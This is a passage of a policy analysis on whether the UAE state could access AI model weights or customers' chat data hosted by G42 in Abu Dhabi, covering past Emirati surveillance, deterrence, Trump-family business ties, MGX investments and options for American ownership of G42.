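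Journalists were potential targets too. Two sources told The Intercept (2019), an American news site, that DarkMatter's operatives had discussed breaking into computers belonging to the site's employees. One source, a member of the hacking team, reported attending the planning meeting. These accounts are evidence of a plan, which is weaker than evidence of a break-in.

The strongest evidence came in September 2021, when the US Justice Department charged three former American intelligence personnel, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, with breaking export control and computer hacking laws. All three had been senior managers at DarkMatter, according to Zero Day's *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program*. Prosecutors said their staff had stolen and used login details for accounts with American companies. The men avoided a trial by agreeing to pay about $1.7 million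 and accept limits on their future work.

Xiao ran Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary, for years before he led G42. (It is unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name.) NDTV reported that this history worried American officials when they were deciding whether to trust G42 with chips. But Xiao wasn't one of the three men charged, and the public accounts of Raven don't place him in its hacking team. G42 told the Associated Press that it had "no connection to DarkMatter, whatsoever". The two companies may have no connection other than Xiao.

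The Emirati government's denial was narrower. Anwar Gargash, then a minister of state for foreign affairs, said in 2019 that the UAE had a cyber capability but didn't target Americans or friendly countries. The prosecutors' later account, which included break-ins to computers in the United States, is hard to reconcile with his statement.

### From dissidents to AI developers

None of these cases involved an AI developer's weights, and the only public allegation about G42 and advanced technology, the missile report, concerned technology it supposedly gave to Huawei. The Senate Banking Democrats didn't allege any theft by the UAE when they attacked its dealings with Washington, though such an allegation would have strengthened their case.

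This is only mild evidence of good behaviour. A successful theft might never become public, and OpenAI has only let organisations process ChatGPT requests in the UAE since August 2026, so there has been little time for anything to go wrong or for anyone to discover it.

The record is much better evidence about the risk to customers' data than about the risk to model weights. Both operations collected information about individuals, and Raven's staff reportedly got some of it by logging in to people's accounts with American companies. A dissident's ChatGPT history would be a similar target. Model weights would be a new kind of target, though a state that considers AI central to its future might well want them.

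Sheikh Tahnoon's role matters more here than Xiao's. CRN's *Microsoft To Invest $1.5B In UAE AI Developer G42* reports that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists called him "the key person behind UAE-orchestrated cyberwarfare against dissidents". The evidence for some of the connections comes from anonymous officials and Marczak's reading of company filings. But the sheikh has been national security adviser since 2016, so he held the post during both operations.

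Most of the evidence is at least seven years old. G42 was a new company with few foreign customers in 2019, and it now has a lot to lose.

### Why the UAE might hold back

Emirati officials say they have tied their country's future to American technology. "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away," Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba says in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Sheikh Tahnoon repeatedly told American officials that AI would be central to the economy after oil, according to NDTV. If Washington stopped chip exports, the campus in Abu Dhabi would gradually become obsolete. G42's approval to receive chips without a licence expires in April 2027.

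The UAE also relies on the United States for its defence, as the war with Iran has made obvious. It became a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status that only India had held before. In July 2026 the two countries set up a joint military task force on AI in Abu Dhabi. Emirati leaders would risk all of this for a model that they can already pay to use and that newer models will soon overtake.

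The embassy also cites a "track record of trust". Mubadala helped to build GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker whose factories in New York and Vermont have made classified chips for the American military for more than 15 years. That is a good record, but those factories are on American soil, where Emirati officials can't enter a building at will. The embassy's other main example, the UAE's civilian nuclear programme, is a closer parallel to keeping American model weights in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati state made a binding promise to Washington not to enrich uranium, and it accepts international inspectors. It has made no comparable public promise about the weights.

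In *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality*, Almheiri (2026), the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, argues that officials build this kind of trust "transaction by transaction", over years. By that reasoning, a single theft could undo a decade's work.

American officials often make a similar argument. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state, called G42's planned system for monitoring chips "a voluntary framework" and "incredibly positive". At Davos in January 2026, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, called the UAE and G42 a critical partner, according to G42 (2026). Microsoft's Brad Smith has relied more on rules than on trust. When he announced the investment in G42, he promised "world-leading standards for safe, trusted, and responsible AI", in coordination with both governments.

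Sheikh Tahnoon's many jobs may also encourage restraint. He oversees the Emirati security services, and if they stole a model, they would endanger G42's chips and MGX's investments, for which he is also responsible. In most countries, an intelligence chief could leave such consequences to the trade ministry. Tahnoon therefore has an unusually strong reason to forbid theft, though a subordinate could still act without his knowledge.

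### Would Washington find out, and would it punish?

The threat of punishment deters a theft only if the thief expects someone to discover it and then do something about it. The expected cost to the state is roughly

chance of discovery × chance of punishment × cost of the punishment.

Suppose that a stolen model is worth $5 billion to the UAE and that losing American chips and goodwill would cost it $100 billion. (Both numbers are invented.) If the chance of discovery is 50% and Washington would then punish the theft 80% of the time, the expected cost is

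0.5 × 0.8 × $100 billion = $40 billion,

and stealing the model would be foolish. If the chances are 10% and 20%, the expected cost is

0.1 × 0.2 × $100 billion = $2 billion.

Now the theft looks worthwhile, even though the punishment would still cost 20 times what the model is worth. So although the UAE would lose more from being discovered than it would gain from the theft, that isn't enough to show that it would be deterred.

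Less money is at stake with a customer's files, and the deterrent is weaker. Washington wouldn't cut off the UAE's chip supply for reading one exile's conversations. If the likely penalty were $100 million, with a 5% chance of discovery and a 10% chance of punishment if discovered, the expected cost would be $500,000, which an intelligence service might consider cheap.

The UAE might not be caught using such access, because G42 could help hide it. American intelligence detected some of G42's Chinese connections, so it might detect a large theft, but it was already looking for those connections. The monitoring system that Helberg praised is meant to catch users who break American export rules, so it wouldn't flag an approved Emirati agency.

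The US government can put pressure on Abu Dhabi when it cares enough, as it did when it used the chip supply to make G42 remove its Chinese equipment. Its response to Emirati surveillance was much milder. American diplomats deleted ToTok from their government phones, and prosecutors pursued three of DarkMatter's American managers but no Emirati officials. Xiao stayed in charge of G42, and Microsoft invested in the company less than five years after the ToTok story. Emirati leaders could reasonably conclude that they would face few consequences if they were caught spying on individuals.

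Supporters of the partnership said that shutting the UAE out would push it towards Beijing, according to The Jerusalem Post. This is one of the main arguments for working with the country, and if officials believe it, they will also hesitate to punish the UAE for a theft by shutting it out. American companies would be reluctant too. Brett McGurk, a former White House coordinator for the Middle East who now advises Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE, asked "how you win the AI race without partners who have massive capital".

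### The Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon

An Emirati investment in World Liberty Financial may have made Washington even more reluctant. The Trump family launched the cryptocurrency company in 2024 with Steve Witkoff, later the president's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump took office, an investment firm backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of it for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later, and World Liberty confirmed it to Weiss for *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (2026).

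The buyers paid half the money immediately. Of that, $187 million went to entities that the Trump family controlled and at least $31 million to entities linked to the Witkoffs, according to The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment* (2026). World Liberty had no products at the time, and the stake carried no rights to its main cryptocurrency token, Ledger Insights noted. Those are odd terms for a purely financial investment. World Liberty replies that the company has since grown and would now be worth well over what the buyers paid.

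The deal also connected World Liberty to G42 directly. Weiss reported that the two men who signed it for the sheikh's side held senior positions at G42. The Senate Banking Democrats identified Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, as new members of World Liberty's board. A third G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

In August 2026 the Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon and his co-investors also held 49% of the holding company for World Liberty's planned bank. A federal regulator had given the bank preliminary approval a few weeks earlier, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026).

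#### MGX and Binance

MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in March 2025. It paid in USD1, a stablecoin World Liberty had just launched. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. As long as people hold the tokens, the issuer can invest the dollars it received for them and keep the interest.

Binance, not the Trump family, received MGX's $2 billion investment, while World Liberty got the use of the dollars behind the tokens. At 4% interest, $2 billion earns $80 million a year, and the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of that, according to a Bloomberg estimate that the Senate Banking Democrats cited. The payment also raised the value of USD1 in circulation from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion, which made a new product look much more successful.

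#### The ten decisions

The Senate Banking Democrats listed ten developments since the World Liberty investment that they said benefited the UAE. IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026) reported their accusations in June. The last column is a judgement of how each development affects the Emirati state's access to AI developers.

| Date | Development | Effect on host-state access |
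|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | The Treasury's foreign investment committee clears G42's stake in the chipmaker Cerebras | Little |
| 8 May 2025 | The Treasury announces a faster review for trusted foreign investors | Some: could make it easier for Emirati funds to buy into developers |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule | A lot: ends planned security conditions for weights abroad |
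| 13 May 2025 | The State Department approves a $1.4 billion arms sale | None directly |
| 14 May 2025 | The two governments reach a preliminary deal on 500,000 chips a year | A lot: brings more models and data to the UAE |
| 29 May 2025 | The financial regulator drops its lawsuit against Binance | None |
| 22 October 2025 | Trump pardons Binance's founder | None |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department approves 35,000 chips for G42 | A lot: lets G42 own the hardware |
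| 22 January 2026 | MGX gets 15% of TikTok's American business | Little for AI developers |
| 23 February 2026 | G42 announces its new security framework as part of a State Department programme | Some: gives G42 a bigger role in checking itself |

The ten items on the list vary in how much they count as favours. The last is an announcement by G42, and the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule helped dozens of countries as well as Nvidia. The list also ends before the July 2026 rule, which did more for Emirati buyers than most of the listed items.

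#### What the sequence can prove

The White House denies any connection. Its spokeswoman Anna Kelly told Weiss that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that "there are no conflicts of interest." Trump said in February that he hadn't known of the investment and that his sons were handling the business. In November he defended keeping his stake in the business, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026).

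The White House counsel told CNN that Witkoff had divested from World Liberty and took no part in official matters that could affect his finances. World Liberty said that any claim of a link to the chip decisions was "100% false". CNN also asked the Emirati embassy for comment, but its story (Jaramillo, *UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company*) included no reply. G42 didn't immediately respond to Weiss. The Emirati embassy attributes the July 2026 upgrade on its website to the UAE's defence partnership and its support for American security interests.

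The favourable decisions followed the investment, but that order alone doesn't show that the investment caused them. The Biden administration had already helped arrange Microsoft's deal with G42, licensed chips for Microsoft's data centres in the UAE, and made the country a Major Defense Partner. On the day the Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for G42, it approved the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, although no Saudi stake in World Liberty is publicly known. The comparison is imperfect because Saudi companies have other deals with the Trump family's businesses.

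Proving an exchange would require more evidence, such as a message or a witness connecting the money to a decision. The Senate Banking Democrats don't offer any. They write that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme, and their evidence supports about that much.

For an AI developer, though, the investment could matter even if nobody promised anything, because deterrence depends on what Emirati leaders expect Washington to do. If OpenAI discovered that someone had copied its weights in Abu Dhabi, the president would have to decide whether to punish Sheikh Tahnoon, who owns a large part of the president's family business. The president might do it anyway, particularly if the theft became public, but Tahnoon could reasonably expect more hesitation than before he bought the stake.

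This protection is limited. The purchase has made several Democrats in Congress more hostile to the UAE, and a later president with no stake in World Liberty could take away the UAE's chip privileges. An Emirati official thinking ten years ahead would have to consider that risk, but it might not matter to one who wanted to use the best available model for only a few months.

### MGX as an investor in AI developers

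A developer that suspected the UAE of taking its data could also stay quiet for financial reasons. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Almheiri mentioned the last two as examples of Emirati investment in leading AI companies. MGX is also one of OpenAI's partners in the Stargate Project, the $500 billion plan to build data centres in the United States. According to CSIS, MGX launched a separate infrastructure fund with Microsoft and BlackRock in 2024.

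Little is public about the rights that came with MGX's shares in the developers. A small investor in a private company usually gets some financial information and perhaps a vote on major changes, such as issuing a new class of shares. A larger investor may negotiate a board seat, as MGX did at TikTok's American business. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a board seat for MGX, and even a director would not ordinarily have a reason to see model weights or customers' conversations.

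MGX's investments may discourage theft, because its stake in OpenAI would lose value if OpenAI's best model leaked to competitors. But the state could keep a stolen model to itself, and secretly reading a customer's files wouldn't affect the share price unless the spying became public.

The bigger concern is the next funding round, because a developer that needs more money has a reason to keep its investors happy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a memo to staff, which Wired published in July 2025, that Gulf investors' implied promise of future money could give them some soft power and make it harder to resist their other requests. He thought Anthropic should seek the money anyway and refuse if they asked for more. That policy is sensible, but it is easier to follow when a company has plenty of other investors, and outsiders can't see whether the company is following it.

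OpenAI has the most to lose by objecting. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that the company was seeking Middle Eastern money for a huge funding round when Sam Altman signed its latest agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026. The crown prince witnessed the signing. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX, which has invested in OpenAI, and G42, which is building OpenAI's data centre and is a partner in OpenAI's contract with the state oil company. A complaint about one of these relationships could put the others at risk.

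If OpenAI had clear proof that someone had stolen its best weights, it would probably object even to a business partner, since the loss could threaten the company. It would face a harder choice over an ambiguous log entry suggesting that someone at Core42 had opened a customer's files. Investigating would mean questioning a partner during a fundraising campaign, and if OpenAI didn't investigate, the customer might never find out. OpenAI could reduce the temptation to ignore such evidence by committing in advance to tell customers about any suspected access, and by giving an outside auditor the same logs its own security team sees.

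## Would American ownership of G42 reduce the exposure?

G42 can buy advanced American chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. To continue after that, it must become a "U.S. company" or win a new approval from BIS. Its executives have discussed selling most of the company to American investors. American ownership might also seem likely to protect AI developers from the Emirati state.

American ownership would probably reduce the exposure a little. American owners could replace managers who answer to Sheikh Tahnoon, and American prosecutors would find it easier to charge the company if it stole a developer's secrets. But the data centres would still be in Abu Dhabi. A sale that permanently secured G42's chip supply would also remove a deadline that gives Washington some influence over the company's security.

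### What counts as a US company?

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that BIS hasn't defined the term. BIS used it only in its explanation of the July 2026 rule, not in the binding text in the Federal Register. BIS would therefore still have to act to preserve the approval, even if Americans bought all of G42.

Morrison Foerster interprets the condition as requiring the two companies to be "U.S.-headquartered", the term BIS uses for Microsoft, OpenAI and the other American companies on its list. A test based on where a company is incorporated would be looser. American export rules already treat any company organised under American law as a "U.S. person", and G42 could set up such a company in Delaware within days.

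BIS takes a stricter approach to Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes BIS guidance of 31 May 2026, which also covers foreign companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. If BIS applied the same logic to G42, a Delaware address wouldn't be enough while the parent company stayed in Abu Dhabi.

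If G42 became American and BIS treated it like the American AI companies on its list, Khazna might no longer need its own licences, and G42 could import controlled equipment besides chips, such as thermal cameras for guarding data centres.

G42 could also stay Emirati and apply again. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* calls the details of that process "thin". BIS hasn't published criteria for chip approvals, but for a related approval covering other sensitive goods, it said it would consider an applicant's compliance capabilities and track record.

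### The reported plans

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan (*«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*, 2026). *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes a much bigger commitment, in which Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would "become a U.S. company, mostly owned by U.S. investors". The difference matters because a company can sell some shares to Americans without giving up control.

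Bloomberg reported on 4 September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that another option was to establish a new entity in the United States. G42 had not made a final decision, and its representative declined to discuss confidential talks.

Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that G42 was also exploring ways to raise billions of dollars from outside investors, according to *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* (Valecha, 2026). G42 could combine the two plans by issuing new shares to American buyers, which would raise money and shrink the Emirati stake.

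G42 hadn't announced a buyer or a new structure by early December, four months before the deadline. Selling most of a company that runs government systems usually takes longer, so a new American entity or an extension from BIS seems more likely by April than a completed sale. G42 already has an American subsidiary, according to UAE Preferred's *UAE's G42 Plans Stateside Expansion* (2025). Bloomberg's *UAE's AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026) reported that Core42 has also taken 20 megawatts of capacity in a converted office building.

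### What each option would change

The table assumes that G42 uses one option at a time, though it could combine them.

| | G42 reincorporates in the US | Americans buy a majority | A separate American company runs the data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law that binds the directors | The law of an American state, probably Delaware | The law of G42's current home | American state law for the operator's directors |
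| Who appoints the managers | The same owners as now | The American owners, unless the sale terms limit them | The operator's owners, possibly including G42 |
| What Emirati shareholders may see | As much as now | Accounts, and board papers if they keep seats | Little about the operator, unless they own part of it |
| Whom American prosecutors could reach more easily | G42 itself | American managers whom the new owners bring in | The operator and its American staff |

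#### Moving the company to Delaware

If G42 reincorporated in Delaware, its directors would have duties to the company and its shareholders, and shareholders could sue them there for breaching those duties. Microsoft could sue if it kept its stake, but OpenAI couldn't, because it is a G42 customer and not known to be a shareholder. The same people would still own G42 and choose its managers, and Sheikh Tahnoon could remain chairman.

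The main benefit would come from criminal law. The American law against stealing trade secrets covers theft abroad if the thief is an American citizen, a permanent resident or an organisation formed under American law. It also covers a foreign thief if some act that furthers the crime takes place in the United States. The law might not apply if today's G42 copied a model entirely within Abu Dhabi, but it would if G42 were incorporated in Delaware.

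Core42 and Khazna would still be separate Emirati companies unless they moved too. If a Khazna technician copied the weights, prosecutors would have to show that the American parent was responsible.

American prosecutors would also have trouble arresting anyone. Moving G42 wouldn't change the nationality of its chief executive, Peng Xiao, whom Lawfare describes as an Emirati citizen, and the United States has no extradition treaty with the UAE. Sheikh Tahnoon could probably claim immunity for anything he did as national security adviser. Prosecutors might charge only Americans, as they did in the DarkMatter case, though they could seek a fine from the company.

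#### Selling a majority to Americans

A majority sale could do more, because it might take Sheikh Tahnoon out of the chain of command. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* named seven people at the board's year-end meeting for 2025, including the chairman. Only two of them, Smith and Durban, represented American investors. A new majority owner could normally appoint most of the directors, replace Xiao and hire a security chief who reported to someone in California. If Tahnoon, as national security adviser, then asked a Core42 manager for a customer's files, he would no longer be the chairman of the manager's company.

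But the sale terms could undo much of this. The Emirati shareholders might keep the chairmanship or a veto over the choice of chief executive. If 20 American funds each bought 3% of G42, Americans would own 60% of it, but an Emirati shareholder with the other 40% would probably still run the company.

An American buyer could also be spending Emirati money. Silver Lake is an American firm, but one of its long-term investment funds received a $2 billion commitment in 2020 from Mubadala, which owns part of G42. A fund like that could satisfy BIS and still have good reasons to avoid upsetting Abu Dhabi.

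Emirati shareholders would still have a right to some information after a sale. Large minority investors usually get regular accounts and budgets, and a director can ask for much more. This information shouldn't include a customer's chat logs, but it might include security audits or plans for new data centres.

The US Defense Department has a stricter model for American contractors with foreign owners. It can require the owners to transfer their voting rights to government-approved American citizens, and it can limit the owners' visits and contact with staff. A similar arrangement would let Emirati investors keep their profits from G42 but remove most of their access to information about its operations. The reports on the talks don't mention such an arrangement.

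Abu Dhabi has reason to resist a full sale. American courts can order an American cloud company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The UAE accepts that risk for the government data it keeps on Azure, but it may not want Americans to own the cloud that Core42 plans for Secret and Top-Secret work. The government might therefore keep part of Core42 out of the sale. A developer would then need to know whether the same engineers worked for both the part that was sold and the part that was kept.

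#### Giving the data centres to a separate American operator

G42 could keep its Emirati owners and transfer its chips and customer contracts to an independent American company. This would protect developers best if the new company also employed the technicians, ran the monitoring and decided who could enter the server halls. G42 would then supply only the building, cooling and power.

Bloomberg's phrase about a new American entity could also describe a much weaker arrangement. If G42 owned the operator and supplied its staff, the company would be legally American, but requests from Abu Dhabi would still reach the same people.

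If Microsoft won its case in London, it could at least try to collect by asking courts to seize G42's American assets, although 20 megawatts of capacity in Minneapolis is small compared with the campus in Abu Dhabi.

### What would stay in Abu Dhabi

The land, the buildings, the power supply and most of the technicians would stay in the UAE under every option. The Emirati state would have the same powers over an American-owned G42, through its police, courts and residence permits, that it already has over Microsoft's sites there.

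American ownership might give managers a better legal reason to refuse an Emirati order. American privacy law generally bars companies that offer communications services to the public from giving the contents of messages to foreign governments. It isn't clear that the law would cover chatbot logs held by an Emirati subsidiary, and it wouldn't protect a manager in Abu Dhabi from arrest for disobeying the order. The new owner would also have the same reasons as Microsoft to settle a dispute quietly.

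#### The effect on Washington's leverage

Leber and colleagues expect American ownership to give the US government more oversight of G42, which is plausible because the government has more legal power over an American company than a foreign one. But it doesn't inspect a company's overseas data centres just because Americans own its shares. Leber and colleagues also found no sign that the UAE had made new security commitments in return for its July privileges.

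A sale could also weaken the pressure that the April deadline puts on G42. TNW argues that ownership appeals to G42 because it is "the only structure that does not need renewing". That overstates G42's security, because BIS could still change its list. But BIS would find it harder to cut off a company with powerful American shareholders, who would lose money and could complain to Congress.

A G42 that stayed Emirati and had to pass an outside audit every year might therefore be safer for an AI developer than an American-owned G42 with permanent approval. BIS could also make regular audits a condition of recognising G42 as American, and require G42 to let developers control access to their own servers.

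### Two earlier cases of split control

Microsoft's cloud in China shows how little the nationality of shareholders can matter. Microsoft supplies the technology, but a Chinese company, 21Vianet, has run the service since 2014, separately from Microsoft's cloud elsewhere. Customers sign contracts with 21Vianet. Its parent has been listed on Nasdaq since 2011, so American investors can freely buy its shares. But the staff who run the service are in China, and Chinese authorities can give them orders.

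Microsoft tried to address German customers' worries about American surveillance without changing its ownership. In the German cloud that it opened in 2016, T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, controlled access to customer data. Microsoft's engineers needed permission from T-Systems or the customer to reach the data, and T-Systems supervised them while they worked. An American court would have had trouble making Microsoft hand over data that it couldn't open on its own.

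The arrangement was expensive, and the service lacked some features of Microsoft's ordinary cloud. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021. The arrangement also offered little protection against Germany itself, because T-Systems had to obey German courts and the German state owned nearly a third of Deutsche Telekom.

If G42 controls access in Abu Dhabi, it is in T-Systems' position. It may keep foreign governments out, but it is badly placed to refuse its own. Protecting a developer from the Emirati state requires a company outside the UAE to approve each visit and administrator login and keep its own copy of the logs. OpenAI could do this itself without anyone buying a share of G42. If Americans bought all of G42 but left the approvals with Khazna's managers in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati police could still go to those managers for access.
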